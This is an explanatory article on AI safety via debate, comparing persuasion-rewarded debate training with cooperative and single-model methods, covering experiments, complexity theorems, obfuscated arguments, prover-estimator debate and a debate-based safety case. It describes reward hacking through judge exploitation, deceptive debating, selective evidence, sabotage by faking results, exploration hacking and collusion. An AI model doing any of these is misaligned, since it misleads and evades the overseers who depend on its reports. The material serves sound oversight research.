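# Does debate training produce more generalisable reasoning than cooperative approaches to truthfulness?

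## What is debate training being compared with?

In debate training, two language models, often copies of the same model, argue over a question in front of a judge, and each earns reward for persuading the judge. *AI safety via debate* (Irving, Christiano and Amodei, 2018) proposed it as a way for people to supervise AI systems more capable than themselves. Other researchers hope to get truthful answers by having the models cooperate. Either both models earn reward when the judge reaches the correct verdict, or they discuss the question until they agree. Researchers in both groups report that their method produces reasoning that holds up on questions the models have not seen before, but they sometimes mean different things by this and vary different factors in their experiments.

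The comparison matters most for questions without a known correct answer. Where there is one, developers can use reinforcement learning from verifiable rewards (RLVR), in which a program checks the model's answer against the correct one and rewards a match. *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF* (Kenton, Janzer and colleagues, 2026) points out that open-ended research, summaries of very long documents and trade-offs between competing values have no such answer to check against. A common substitute is reinforcement learning from AI feedback (RLAIF), in which a second model judges the answer and its verdict becomes the reward. This judge may well be weaker than the model being trained, and it makes systematic errors, such as favouring an authoritative tone. The stronger model can find these errors and use them to earn reward without answering any better. This is judge exploitation,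 a form of reward hacking. An opponent who points out mistakes might prevent it, and so might a cooperative partner.

### How a debate runs

In the game Irving and colleagues propose, two debaters see a question and each states an answer (the answers may be the same). They then take turns making short statements, up to a fixed limit. A judge reads the question, answers and statements, and picks a winner. The game is zero-sum, meaning one debater's gain is the other's loss, and each debater tries to maximise its probability of winning. In their example, the question is where to go on holiday. Alice proposes Alaska and Bob proposes Bali, which sounds warmer, so the judge leans towards Bob. Alice objects that the traveller's passport will not arrive in time for Bali. Bob replies that an expedited passport takes only two weeks. The judge does not need to know anything about passports beforehand,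 because each debater raises the facts that help its side.

Experiments with language models tend to be more rigid. In *Training Language Models to Win Debates with Self-Play Improves Judge Accuracy*, Arnesen, Rein and Michael (2024) give each debater one of two answers to defend. In one transcript, the debaters argue about why a family in a science-fiction story is travelling together. The first must argue that they are missionaries who want to colonise new planets, and quotes a character's plan to build up a community. The second must argue that the family wants to make money, and quotes the grandfather's boast about a hundred million dollars. In the next turn, each accuses the other of misreading the passage it quoted. The judge, also a language model, then chooses a side and gives a probability for its choice.

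Suppose the missionary answer is correct and the judge puts 70% on it. A persuasion reward gives 0.7 to the debater who defended that answer and 0.3 to the opponent. A shared truth reward gives both debaters the probability the judge puts on the correct answer, so each receives 0.7. If the opponent had argued more cleverly and the judge had put only 40% on the correct answer, the persuasion reward would have given 0.4 to the debater who defended it and 0.6 to the opponent. The shared truth reward would have given 0.4 to each.

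More generally, if the judge puts probability *p* on the correct answer, the debaters on the correct and wrong sides receive *p* and 1 − *p* in the persuasion game, and both receive *p* in the shared-reward game. The debater on the correct side therefore has the same incentive in both games. Only the other debater's incentive changes, since it gains 0.3 by misleading the judge in the persuasion game and loses 0.3 by doing so in the shared-reward game. If the rules require that debater to defend the wrong answer, a shared reward gives it a reason to argue badly on purpose.

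A trainer can compute the persuasion reward from the judge's number alone, but computing the shared truth reward requires knowing which answer was correct. This form of cooperation therefore needs labels for the correct answers, at least during training, and debate was attractive because such labels were missing.

In practice, studies use variations on this scheme. Arnesen and colleagues use the judge's confidence directly as the reward. They also tried its logarithm, but that debater narrowly lost to the one trained on plain confidence. Kenton and colleagues ask the judge for a verdict eight times and average the votes, so a 6–2 split gives the players 0.75 and 0.25. In debates between people, Michael, Mahdi and colleagues (2023), in *Debate Helps Supervise Unreliable Experts*, scored each debater by the base-2 logarithm of the probability the judge gave to their side. A 70/30 verdict gives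 about −0.51 and −1.74, and the rule penalises heavy defeats severely. The two scores do not sum to a constant, so the game is not strictly zero-sum, but the debaters' interests are still opposed.

In debate training, the opponent is usually a copy of the model itself. This is self-play, the method behind the strongest programs for Go and chess. In the experiment by Kenton and colleagues, a single model plays both parts, each making up about half of every training batch, and training on either part updates the same weights. If two copies improve at the same pace, the win rate may stay flat while both learn, so researchers match a model against earlier and later versions of itself or hold a tournament among versions.

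The comparison must also separate debate used in training from debate used when answering questions. Irving and colleagues note that after training, the game can stop as soon as the models have stated their answers. If the training worked, the user gets a better answer without seeing a debate. Many papers with "debate" in the title instead leave the model's weights unchanged and have several copies discuss each question. Any accuracy this adds is lost when the model answers without the discussion.

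### Reward and conversation

Two independent choices define each of these set-ups, which gives four combinations. The reward can be competitive or shared, and the rules of the conversation can either assign each model a side in advance or let the models choose and revise their own answers. Studies often change both the reward and the rules at once.

Arnesen and colleagues assign debaters a side and reward them competitively. Keeping the competitive reward but letting debaters choose which answer to defend is closer to the original proposal, although there a debater who switches answers midway admits defeat. Kenton and colleagues use a version in which one model gives its own solution to a mathematics problem and a critic argues that the solution is wrong.

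Debaters can share a reward even when they are assigned sides. *Optimizing for Persuasion Improves LLM Generalization* (Reedi, Gaven and colleagues, 2025) keeps the debate procedure fixed and changes only what counts as success. In one condition, individual debating strategies are rated by the debates they win. In the other, pairs of strategies are rated as a team by how often the judge finds the correct answer. The study selects among written prompts and does not change the model's weights, so it is not training in the usual sense, but its design is still the cleanest for isolating the effect of the reward.

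The fourth combination, shared reward with free discussion, is what most people would picture as cooperation. In *Training Generalizable Collaborative Agents via Strategic Risk Aversion* (2026), two models train as teammates on school mathematics problems. Each answers alone, then reads both answers and revises its own.

Free discussion can also be compared with debate without training the models. *Collaborative Disagreement Resolution for Scalable Oversight* (Jiang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) compares a debate in which neither model may give up its initial answer with a discussion in which each may keep its answer or adopt the other's. The models look for the premise or step on which they differ, and a weaker judge reads the result. The study changes the models' instructions and conversation but doesn't use a reward to train them, so a good result for collaboration is no evidence that training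 models to collaborate makes them better reasoners. Jiang and colleagues also assume that the models broadly follow their instructions and reason reliably, an assumption that debate was meant to make less necessary.

Some papers use "debate" for methods that have no winner, which would be better called "multi-agent discussion". In *Improving Factuality and Reasoning in Language Models through Multiagent Debate* (2023), models exchange answers over several rounds and usually converge on a single one. *Self-Improvement of Language Models by Post-Training on Multi-Agent Debate* (Samanta, Magesh and colleagues, 2025) turns such a discussion into a training signal. Three copies of a model answer, read one another's reasoning and answer again, and training then favours the reasoning that led to the majority answer. This needs no answer key, but the majority must be right more often than not, because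 if two of the three copies settle on the same mistake, training reinforces it. In *MADA-RL* (2026), a critic in a discussion earns reward for matching the known answer more reliably than the models whose answers it reads, which makes the method closer to RLVR than to debate. *Towards a Theory of Learnability via Debate* (Lechner, Pathak and colleagues, 2026) mathematically defines a cooperative variant of the debate protocol as a way of learning from a judge.

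Three of the usual baselines, RLVR, RLAIF and consultancy, involve only one model, so outperforming them does not show that debate is better than cooperation. In consultancy, which Michael and colleagues introduced, a single expert argues for one answer, which is correct half of the time, and the judge hears no reply. They designed it as a worst case of reinforcement learning from human feedback, the standard method of steering a model with people's ratings, because raters who cannot check an answer may reward whatever sounds true. A consultant arguing for the wrong answer is trying to deceive the judge, so consultancy is not a cooperative baseline.

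Arnesen and colleagues add two stronger versions of this baseline. In ensembled consultancy, the judge hears the case for each answer separately and the experimenter averages the verdicts. For example, if the judge is 80% confident in A after hearing the case for A, and 60% confident in B (so 40% in A) after hearing the case for B, the average for A is 60%. In double consultancy, the judge reads both cases together, but neither consultant has seen the other's. The judge then has almost everything a debate would offer, but no rebuttal. samarnesen (2024) explains in *NYU Debate Training Update* that the training differs too, since consultants learn to win when the judge hears them alone.

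| Set-up | Who argues | What earns reward | Does the reward need the correct answer? | Example |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Debate training | Two opponents | The judge's belief in one's own side | No | Arnesen and colleagues |
| "Cooperative": truth-rewarded debaters | Two debaters with assigned sides | The judge's belief in the correct answer, shared | Yes | Reedi and colleagues |
| "Cooperative": collaborative discussion | Two models that may change their answers | Nothing, as there is no training | Not applicable | Jiang and colleagues |
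| "Cooperative": training towards consensus | Three copies that may change their answers | Agreement with the majority | No | Samanta and colleagues |
| Solo: consultancy | One model with an assigned side | The judge's belief in that side | No | Arnesen and colleagues |
| Solo: RLAIF | One model with its own answer | The judge's approval | No | Kenton and colleagues |
| Solo: RLVR | One model with its own answer | A match with the answer key | Yes | Kenton and colleagues |

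### A story the judge cannot read

Much of the evidence on debate comes from one test, *QuALITY* (Pang, Parrish and colleagues, 2021). It has 6,737 multiple-choice questions, each with four options, about English texts that average around 5,000 tokens (a token is a word or part of one). Many of the texts are science-fiction stories from the 1950s to the 1970s. To find the difficult questions, the researchers gave some annotators 45 seconds per question, enough to skim the text or search for a keyword but not to read it. The questions that most of these annotators got wrong form the HARD subset, about half of the total. People who could take their time reading answered 93.5% of all the questions correctly and 89.1% of the HARD ones.

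Debate researchers adapted the test so that the debaters read the story, but the judge sees only their arguments and the passages they quote. In the study by Michael and colleagues, the software marked genuine quotations, so debaters could choose misleading passages but couldn't invent them. A round of debate could reveal at most 1.8% of an average story. Debate researchers also cut the four answer options to two, so a judge who guesses is right 50% of the time. For the wrong answer, Michael and colleagues and Arnesen and colleagues use the option that annotators found most tempting. Reedi and colleagues use whichever option follows the correct one in the dataset's order, which may be much easier to refute.

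Hiding the text from the judge makes the debaters better informed than the judge, but not more capable. Jiang and colleagues consider this a poor substitute for a real difference in ability, because a judge who hasn't read the story but can follow every argument is better placed than one who can't follow the arguments. Kenton and colleagues avoid this problem by using mathematics, where they hide nothing and use a less capable model as the judge. Results from the two kinds of experiment may differ.

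### Four meanings of "generalisable"

Reedi and colleagues measure the generalisation gap, which is accuracy on training questions minus accuracy on new questions of the same kind. A large gap suggests that a model, or a prompt, has picked up peculiarities of the training questions. But a small gap doesn't necessarily mean good performance, since a judge who tosses a coin between two answers has a gap of zero. Similarly, a model that scores 75% on both training and new questions has no gap, yet it gets five more new questions wrong in every hundred than a model that scores 90% in training and 80% on new questions.

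Something similar happened in the mathematics experiments of Kenton and colleagues, where the difference between training reward and reward on held-out problems was much larger for RLVR than for either method that used a judge. RLVR still reached the highest accuracy on the held-out problems, 77.3% at its peak against 74.7% for debate and 72.6% for the single-model baseline. Accuracy on new questions is therefore a separate meaning of "generalisable", and the more useful one for someone who wants correct answers.

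Transfer is more demanding because it requires improvement on kinds of task not used in training. Samanta and colleagues test for it with science and common-sense questions from benchmarks that their models did not train on. Neither the gap nor the accuracy on held-out questions from the same source can establish transfer, since a debater that has learned to quote short stories effectively may have learned nothing useful for mathematics.

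The remaining meaning concerns time. Accuracy can rise early in training and then fall as the model learns to exploit its judge. A developer would need an answer key to see when accuracy peaked and keep that version of the model, so Kenton and colleagues give more weight to whether accuracy lasts through many training steps than to how high it climbs.

These comparisons also differ in whose accuracy they measure. Arnesen and colleagues and Reedi and colleagues assign each debater a side, so the debaters never choose an answer, and the studies instead report how often the judge is right after reading the debate. This measures how informative the arguments are to one particular judge. Kenton and colleagues score the trained model's own final answer, which is closer to what a user would receive, but the score would not reveal whether the model reached a correct answer through faulty reasoning.

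## Why might an opponent improve a model's reasoning?

Irving and colleagues base their proposal on the claim that, in a debate, it is harder to lie than to refute a lie. If this is true for a given judge and kind of question, a debater that defends a false answer will usually lose to an equally strong opponent, and training debaters to win will favour well-supported true answers. They add that only experiments can establish whether the claim is true in a particular setting.

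Based on this claim, they hope that in every Nash equilibrium of the game, meaning a pair of strategies where neither debater can do better by changing only its own, both debaters would tell the truth as convincingly as they can. They also hope that self-play would bring models close to such an equilibrium, and that the resulting models would be about as capable as models trained without safety measures.

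Irving and colleagues make a more tentative case that debate improves reasoning. In self-play, each debater faces an opponent of about its own strength, so the task gets harder as the model improves. They also suggest that looking for counterarguments is a good way to think, and that a strong model may learn to raise objections to its own answer before giving it. Their 2018 paper presents this as a conjecture and includes no experiment on it. Some psychologists have a related theory about why people reason.

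### Narrowing a dispute to one step

The main theoretical support for debate comes from complexity theory, which classifies problems by how the time or memory needed to solve them grows with their size. Irving and colleagues replace the human judge with an algorithm that runs in polynomial time, meaning its running time grows no faster than some fixed power of the question's length. They put no limit on the debaters' computing power.

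A judge that answers alone can handle the problems in the class P, those an algorithm can solve in polynomial time. If a single model proposes a solution and the judge only checks it, the class becomes NP. A large sudoku is an example, since filling it in may take very long but checking a completed grid is quick. An opponent extends the range further. Suppose Alice makes an argument *x* about question *q*, Bob replies with *y*, and the judge *H* then accepts or rejects Alice's claim. Alice can be sure of winning if

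∃*x* ∀*y* *H*(*q*, *x*, *y*) = 1,

that is, if there is an argument *x* that the judge accepts whatever Bob replies. Each further turn adds another "there is" or "for every" to the formula. When the number of turns can grow polynomially with the length of the question, the class is PSPACE, which contains every problem that a computer can solve with a polynomial amount of memory, however long it takes. The theorem is that for any problem in PSPACE, there is a polynomial-time judge with which optimal play in a debate gives the correct answer.

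Irving and colleagues illustrate this with the example of counting prime numbers. In a small version, Alice claims there are seven primes below 16, when there are six. She must give a count for each half of the range, and the two counts must add up to seven. She says there are four below 8, which is true, and three from 8 to 15, where there are really two. Bob disputes the upper half. Alice then claims one prime from 8 to 11 and two from 12 to 15, and Bob disputes the count for 12 to 15. She claims one prime among 12 and 13 and one among 14 and 15. Bob disputes 14 and 15, so Alice has to say which of them is prime, and she chooses 15. The judge sees that 15 is 3 × 5, and Alice loses.

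The judge has added a few small numbers and checked whether one number is prime. A range of sixteen numbers takes four splits, and a range of a million takes about twenty. If Alice had given the true count and split it correctly each time, Bob would not have reached a false claim, whichever part of the range he disputed.

Bob's job is much harder than the judge's, since he has to know which half contains the error. This is easy below 16, but for very large ranges it may take more computation than any real debater could do. *Scalable AI Safety via Doubly-Efficient Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and Piliouras, 2023) presents protocols in which the honest debater needs only polynomially many steps, even if a dishonest opponent uses exponentially many. However, the debaters must write out the whole argument in a form that a person could check. *Debate, Oracles, and Obfuscated Arguments* explains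 that this written argument can be far too long to produce even when the model's own computation is short. Debaters would then still need a way to explore only part of the argument.

Irving and colleagues call their result an analogy and don't expect machine learning to solve all of PSPACE. The theorem shows how much a weak judge could learn from perfect players, but not how a model becomes a perfect player or what it learns in the process.

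### Comparison with adversarial training

Adversarial training is a method of making models less vulnerable to inputs designed to mislead them, and it too uses an opponent. The standard objective is

min over *θ* of E₍ₓ,ᵧ₎ [ max over *δ* in *S* of *L*(*θ*, *x* + *δ*, *y*) ],

where *θ* stands for the model's parameters, *x* for an input with correct label *y*, and *S* for the changes an attacker may make to the input. The loss *L* measures how wrong the model's output is. The attacker picks the change *δ* that makes the loss as large as possible, and the trainer adjusts the model to reduce this worst-case loss on average.

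As an invented example, suppose a spam filter has a loss of 0.9 on messages with misspelled words and 0.5 on messages with a friendly greeting. The attacker misspells words. Training on these messages reduces that loss to 0.3, so the attacker switches to friendly greetings. An adaptive attacker keeps supplying examples of whatever the model currently does worst, whereas a fixed collection of misspelled messages would have kept training the filter on a problem it had mostly solved.

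A debate opponent could improve a model's reasoning by exploiting its repeated mistakes. If a model often loses minus signs in its algebra, an opponent can win by checking the signs. The model then gets more reward if it checks them itself, and the opponent has to find a different mistake. Since the same bad habit lowers the model's reward on many problems, correcting it could help on new problems too. This is probably the best reason to expect debate training to generalise, but the judge must be able to tell a real sign error from an invented one.

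The corresponding objective for debate training makes this dependence visible. If *J*(*q*, *A*, *B*) is the probability that the judge gives to *A*'s side after a debate with *B* on question *q*, the objective is

max over *A* of min over *B* of E_q [ *J*(*q*, *A*, *B*) ].

An attacker in adversarial training gains only by making the model's output worse relative to the correct label *y*. The debate objective contains no such label, so an opponent gains whenever the judge's confidence in the other side falls, whether it found a real mistake or persuaded the judge of one that doesn't exist. The debater defending an answer can exploit the judge too, and Kenton and colleagues measured how much this happens in practice. Self-play in Go avoids this problem because the rules determine the winner without error.

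The two methods also differ in what the opponent can change. The attacker changes the input, so the model trains on cases that were not in its data. A debater attacks an answer to a question that the trainer chose, and has no reason to look for other questions on which the model would fail. Irving and colleagues state that they did not design debate to solve robustness problems such as adversarial examples and distributional shift (a change in the kind of input between training and use), which they leave to other methods.

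The paper's only model experiment illustrates how an opponent can both help a judge and exploit it. Two players see an image of a handwritten digit. The honest player names the true digit, the liar names a false one, and they take turns revealing pixels to the judge, a small neural network that sees only those pixels. When the judge sees six random pixels instead, it identifies 59.4% of the digits. After a six-pixel debate, the honest player wins on 88.9% of the images. With four pixels, the figures are 48.2% and 85.2%. In these debates, the liar must commit to one false digit from the start. If the liar can adapt, the honest player's win rate with six pixels falls to 74.4%.

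The judge's errors on random pixels were fairly scattered, but the successful lies were concentrated on 8 and 9. A liar could easily pass off a 5 as an 8 or a 4 as a 9. Irving and colleagues think this happened because players could not reveal black pixels, so the honest player could not point to an empty area where an 8 would have a stroke. The liar found this systematic weakness in the judge just by searching for winning moves. The players were search algorithms with full access to the judge, a setup the researchers treat as the limiting case of debaters with no generalisation error. The experiment therefore gives no evidence of how trained debaters would handle new images.

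Rewarding persuasion may teach models to deceive, and one alternative is to reward both models for honesty. Irving and colleagues rejected this because, without a prior definition of honesty that a trainer could score, the models could collude on statements that are consistent with each other but false. A shared truth reward avoids this collusion by scoring answers against an answer key. An experiment in which such a reward does well therefore doesn't resolve their objection for questions without an answer key.

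### Flaws that nobody can find

An opponent can correct only the errors it can locate. In *Debate update* (2020), Barnes and Christiano reported on debates between people, many of them about physics problems, that tested the 2018 protocol. They found remedies for several dishonest tactics. For example, they dealt with ambiguous statements by letting a debater question a saved copy of the opponent that did not know how the debate had continued. They found no remedy for what they called obfuscated arguments. A dishonest debater could often build a long argument that both sides knew was wrong somewhere, although neither could find the faulty step.

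Their simplest illustration uses RSA-2048, a very large number that a quick test shows to be composite but whose factors nobody knows. The honest debater says that it has smaller prime factors and gives a proof that the test is reliable. The dishonest debater picks some number *X* and argues that there is no prime factor below *X* and none above it. The honest debater knows that one of these claims is false, but reliably identifying which one would amount to factoring the number. The dishonest debater can make the same complaint about the honest proof, claiming that it contains a mistake but that they can't say where.

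Barnes and Christiano do not think this particular trick would succeed, since the honest debater might convince the judge that checking the proof is much easier than factoring the number. They found the physics debates more worrying. They laid out two honest arguments as trees of claims, and each tree already had around 30 claims with less than half of it expanded. The largest disagreement over any final claim was between about 100% and 96% confidence. The judge often had to be at least 99% sure to side with the honest debater, which Barnes and Christiano considered unreasonable to expect.

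They also describe a general recipe, in which the dishonest debater chooses a claim that would probably be true if its answer were right and has about an even chance of being true otherwise. It assumes the claim, uses it to support the answer and repeats the process. If the claims are independent, the chance that ten of them are all true is about one in a thousand, so the argument almost certainly contains a falsehood, but the debater doesn't know which claim is false.

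If this tactic wins, debate training will reward long arguments that nobody can check, even when both debaters know the right answer. Barnes and Christiano conclude that debate may still verify arguments too long for an unaided person to check, but that these arguments may have to be small compared with the computation used in training. They also distinguish knowledge that comes from step-by-step reasoning, which is mainly what debate checks, from knowledge that comes from generalising over many examples. An expert may be right to trust an intuition that no argument of reasonable length could justify to a layperson.

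### Estimating where the flaw might be

*Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues, 2025) proposes, in response, a protocol in which the opponent no longer has to find the flaw. One model, the prover, gives an answer and breaks the argument for it into subclaims. The other, the estimator, estimates the probability that each subclaim is true. The prover then picks a subclaim whose probability it considers wrong, says whether it is too high or too low, and breaks that subclaim down further. In each round, the prover earns reward if the estimator's new probabilities are inconsistent with its previous estimate in the direction the prover predicted. In the last round, human judgement replaces the estimator's probabilities. The game is again zero-sum.

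Suppose the prover claims that a large composite number is prime because it has no factor in any of ten intervals. Neither model can tell which interval contains a factor, so the estimator can give each a 10% chance of containing one. The prover will probably pick an interval without a factor, so the estimate is off by only 10 percentage points. After another split into ten, the error falls to about one point. The prover's reward is proportional to these errors, so it gains very little from the obfuscated argument.

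The same strategy could defeat a true argument. If an honest prover's conclusion depends on a hundred subclaims all being correct, an estimator that doubts each one slightly can make the conclusion look improbable. Brown-Cohen and colleagues therefore require the argument to be stable. An argument is *ρ*-stable if, whenever each subclaim's answer is wrong with probability at most *ε*, the conclusion changes with probability at most *ρ* × *ε*. A small *ρ* means the conclusion can still hold despite some mistakes.

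One example is a drug that two thirds of studies find effective. Of 60 studies, 40 are favourable, and removing the majority would require overturning ten of them. If a random quarter of the favourable studies are flawed, each has a 25% chance of being overturned, and the majority is certain to disappear. The conclusion is therefore stable with *ρ* = 4, whether there are 60 studies or 600. A proof with 100 steps that must all be correct has *ρ* = 100, because a 1% chance of error at each step could be arranged so that exactly one step is always wrong.

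For stable arguments whose subclaims the prover can answer, an honest prover has an expected payoff of at least 1/*ρ*^(*d*+1), where *d* is the depth to which the argument divides. For any prover, some estimator limits the average payoff to that minimum times the prover's accuracy, plus a small error. A prover that is right 60% of the time can be held to about 60% of the minimum. Honest provers may lose when an argument is unstable, which makes the protocol less useful. The limit still applies, however, so instability doesn't let dishonest provers win on average.

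The stability condition excludes many arguments that people consider careful reasoning, including mathematical proofs that depend on every step. Brown-Cohen and colleagues suggest that debaters might prove mathematical subclaims in Lean, a language in which a computer can check proofs, and use this kind of debate only for conclusions that rest on many uncertain pieces of evidence. An earlier version of their paper had an error in its main theorem, which they corrected in the July 2026 version by defining stability using the probability of error in each subclaim separately.

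The theorem also shows that a good estimator exists without showing how to train one. The upper bound on the estimator's size contains the factor 2^(3*q*), where *q* is the number of subclaims per round. With ten subclaims, this factor is about a billion. The proof builds the estimator using a procedure that consults the true answers at every step, and the paper says nobody could run this procedure in practice. We don't yet know whether ordinary training would find such an estimator.

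### Correct verdicts with selective evidence

Even when debates always end in the correct verdict, debaters have some freedom in how they argue. Holland, Zhu and Xue (2026), in *When Honesty is Not Enough in AI Debate*, give the example of a debate about whether a bridge is unsafe. The bridge is unsafe, and one debater can prove it. But that debater has a second goal, which is to convince the judge that neglected maintenance caused the damage, so it picks evidence of danger that also suggests poor maintenance. The judge reaches the right verdict on safety but may also form a belief about the cause, which nobody has debated.

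Holland and colleagues analyse this in the doubly-efficient protocol that Brown-Cohen and colleagues published in 2023. One debater reports a probability for each step of a computation, and the opponent can stop the debate to challenge a report. Both debaters estimate these probabilities from samples, so the rules must tolerate small differences between their estimates. A debater can use this tolerance to shift every report slightly in a direction that depends on a hidden fact. Holland and colleagues prove that if the shift stays below a certain size, the debater's chance of winning remains within about 1.4 percentage points of the probability that the computation gives to that debater's side. Meanwhile, the information that the reports carry about the hidden fact grows at least in proportion to the number of steps and the square of the shift, until it levels off.

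This guarantee covers only tiny shifts, which must be smaller than 1/2400 even for the least sensitive computations in the theorem. Ignoring constant factors that the theorem doesn't specify, a shift of that size would take millions of steps to reveal much. As a partial remedy, Holland and colleagues let the opponent also challenge the average error over a window of recent steps. An honest debater then still wins with probability at least 3/5, while a debater with a persistent shift large enough for the test to detect wins with probability at most 1/150. Longer windows detect smaller shifts but require more work from the verifier.

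These are theorems about an idealised protocol, and the paper does not demonstrate that language models use the tactic. But the theorems show that when training rewards only the verdict, two debaters can earn nearly the same reward while choosing their evidence for different reasons, so the reward does little to favour one over the other.

### Other ways of supervising stronger models

Several other proposals aim to supervise models on tasks that people can't easily judge. In iterated amplification, a person divides a hard question into subquestions, a model answers them, and the person combines the answers. The model then learns to produce the combined answer directly. In recursive reward modelling, which Jan Leike and colleagues proposed in 2018, a person evaluates a model's work with help from AI assistants, and the model is trained on those evaluations. Critique training teaches a model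 to find faults in answers. In market making, which Evan Hubinger proposed in 2020, one model predicts what a person will eventually believe about a question, while another supplies information intended to change that prediction.

| Proposal | Who is trained | For what |
|---|---|---|
| Debate | Two opponents | Winning the judge's verdict |
| Iterated amplification | One model that answers questions | Matching the answer a person assembled from its earlier answers |
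| Recursive reward modelling | A model doing a task, and assistants that help evaluate it | The model for a high rating from the assisted person; the assistants for useful help with the evaluation |
| Critique training | A critic | Criticisms that people rate as helpful, or that identify known mistakes |
| Market making | A forecaster and an adversary | The forecaster for predicting the person's final belief; the adversary for moving the forecast |

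Irving and colleagues came up with debate while trying to understand amplification, which they consider closely related. In theory, amplification can also reach PSPACE, by repeatedly dividing questions into smaller ones. In its basic form, though, it needs a person, or a model imitating one, to think of useful subquestions, whereas in debate the opponent looks for the weak point. If a person can compare any two holiday destinations, a debate can find the best one in two turns, with Alice naming a destination and Bob naming a better one if he can. Amplification would have to compare destinations in pairs, as in a knockout tournament, which takes about ten levels for a thousand destinations. Training the model that asks the subquestions as an opponent of the model that answers them would remove this difference.

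Amplification doesn't reward a model for winning an argument, but Brown-Cohen and colleagues note that obfuscation still affects it and other methods that break questions down. Removing the competition would therefore not be enough to solve the problem. Market making keeps an adversary and uses a person's final belief as the standard, so, like debate, it depends on a fallible judge.

### What training would have to achieve

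Buhl, Pfau and colleagues (2025), in *An alignment safety case sketch based on debate*, work out what a developer would need to show before relying on debate training. A safety case is a structured argument, with evidence, that a system is safe for a particular use. Theirs concerns a somewhat superhuman model that does AI research inside a company and might sabotage it, for example by faking results. The developer would have to defend four claims:

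1. Training has brought the debaters close to a global equilibrium of the game.
2. At any such equilibrium, the model is wrong in no more than a small fraction of cases.
3. The error rate stays below a set limit during deployment.
4. Errors at that rate cannot cause unacceptable harm.

A plateau in reward is not enough to establish the first claim, because a model might deliberately avoid trying certain successful arguments so that training never reinforces them. Researchers call this exploration hacking. One test would be to keep training the estimator while holding the prover fixed. If the prover's reward hardly falls, that is some evidence that the estimator was not holding back good objections. Buhl and colleagues list several such ideas but say that nobody yet knows how to obtain reliable guarantees.

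The second claim requires a protocol that defeats obfuscated arguments, and judges without serious systematic errors. Random errors should average out over training, but a bias that most judges share would not. Buhl and colleagues also worry that a prover could use the same word in different senses in different subclaims, each of which might look correct on its own. Cross-examination can expose such inconsistencies, but prover-estimator debate has no equivalent check.

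For the third claim, Buhl and colleagues continue the debates during deployment, evaluate every action and retrain the model at regular intervals, so they do not rely on honesty carrying over from training to new situations. This works only where a few mistakes between updates do little damage, so they place the research model in an offline data centre and reset it after each run. For uses where a single error could be disastrous, they would need a guarantee that honesty generalises, and they conclude that current techniques do not support a strong argument for one.

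*Clear, Compelling Arguments* (2026) criticises alignment safety cases more broadly. Established safety engineering uses safety cases to help identify and reduce hazards throughout a system's life, but the paper finds that AI alignment work does this rarely or insufficiently. Retraining during deployment partly meets this criticism, but the sketch by Buhl and colleagues still relies mainly on theorems and assumptions that nobody has tested together.

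A debater could memorise the correct answer to every training question, along with the best reply to every objection. No opponent could beat it on those questions, so honesty would win at equilibrium, but the debater couldn't answer anything else. Brown-Cohen and colleagues' theorem rules this out by averaging over all questions from a given source, including those the model has not seen. If training reached equilibrium for the whole source, the model would be accurate on new questions from it. But a real training run uses only a sample of those questions, and the theorem doesn't cover other kinds of task.

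A model could also come to reason better without approaching equilibrium, by learning from objections to check its work. It is less clear whether the improvement would last. Irving and colleagues describe a possible cycle in which both debaters become honest, lose the ability to expose lies because they no longer meet any, and then one starts lying again and wins. Keeping earlier versions of the model as opponents might prevent this. The first AlphaGo program trained against such a pool, but its successors did not, and Irving and colleagues knew of no theory that explained why self-play remained stable.

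## Do models learn more from a judge as opponents or as partners?

The equilibrium results for debate assume that the debaters know how the judge decides, but a model in training has to learn from many verdicts which answers and arguments the judge accepts. Lechner and colleagues treat debate as this kind of learning problem and ask whether the two debaters should oppose each other or work together. They prioritise learning because they expect AI systems to surpass people mainly by learning more about the world. They doubt that any system will solve the hardest cases of problems that complexity theorists consider intractable.

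### The learning problem

In each round, two debaters receive a question with two possible answers. The Proposer argues for one answer, and the Responder replies to each argument. The judge then gives a verdict on which answer is correct. The debaters have a list of rules the judge might be following, but they don't know which one it is. They see the verdict, which may be wrong, but never the correct answer.

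The judge's verdict can differ from the correct answer, which is defined as the only answer the Proposer can defend under the judge's rule against every possible reply. The judge may reject that answer if the Proposer defends it badly, or accept a wrong one if the Responder misses the right objection. Lechner and colleagues count the rounds in which the Proposer gives a wrong answer, whatever the verdict.

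A debater's *loss* is the number of rounds in which the verdict goes against it. Its *regret* counts only the lost rounds that it could have won if it had known the judge's rule. A Proposer that knew the rule could win every round, so its regret equals its loss. The Responder cannot win when the Proposer gives the correct answer with arguments that no reply can overturn. Lechner and colleagues call these rounds irrefutable and subtract them from the Responder's loss to get its regret.

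The two regrets together limit the number of wrong answers. Suppose that 60 of 100 rounds are irrefutable, and that the Proposer loses 30 rounds and the Responder 70. The Proposer's regret is 30 and the Responder's is 70 − 60 = 10. All the answers in the irrefutable rounds were correct, so at most 40 answers were wrong, which is the sum of the regrets. In general, with *T* rounds, *U* of them irrefutable, and losses *L*_P and *L*_R for the two debaters,

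wrong answers ≤ *T* − *U* = *L*_P + (*L*_R − *U*),

because exactly one debater loses each round.

### An opponent that stops objecting

Lechner and colleagues use a very small game to show why the Responder should minimise regret and not loss. The same question comes up in every round, with 0 or 1 as the correct answer. Each debater makes one argument, which is also just a 0 or a 1. One of the Proposer's two arguments is decisive, and after hearing it, the judge gives the correct answer whatever the Responder says. After the other argument, the judge repeats whatever the Responder says. There are four possible judges:

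| Correct answer | Decisive argument | Verdict if the Proposer argues 0 | Verdict if the Proposer argues 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 | The Responder's choice |
| 0 | 1 | The Responder's choice | 0 |
| 1 | 0 | 1 | The Responder's choice |
| 1 | 1 | The Responder's choice | 1 |

The Proposer chooses one of two answers and one of two arguments, and only the correct answer with the decisive argument is safe against every reply. It picks a combination at random, keeps it as long as it wins, and switches to an untried one when it loses. At worst, it loses one round with each combination it tries before the safe one. There are equally likely to be zero, one, two or three of these, so it loses at most 1.5 rounds on average.

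In the worst case for the Responder, the Proposer finds the safe combination immediately and the Responder loses all *T* rounds whatever it does. All the Responder's strategies therefore have the same worst-case loss, so even a Responder that always agrees with the Proposer counts as optimal. With probability 1/4, the Proposer starts with the wrong answer and the indecisive argument. That Responder agrees, the judge repeats the wrong answer, and the Proposer wins. The Proposer then has no incentive to change, so it gives the wrong answer in every round. This case alone makes the expected number of wrong answers at least *T*/4, or 25 in 100 rounds.

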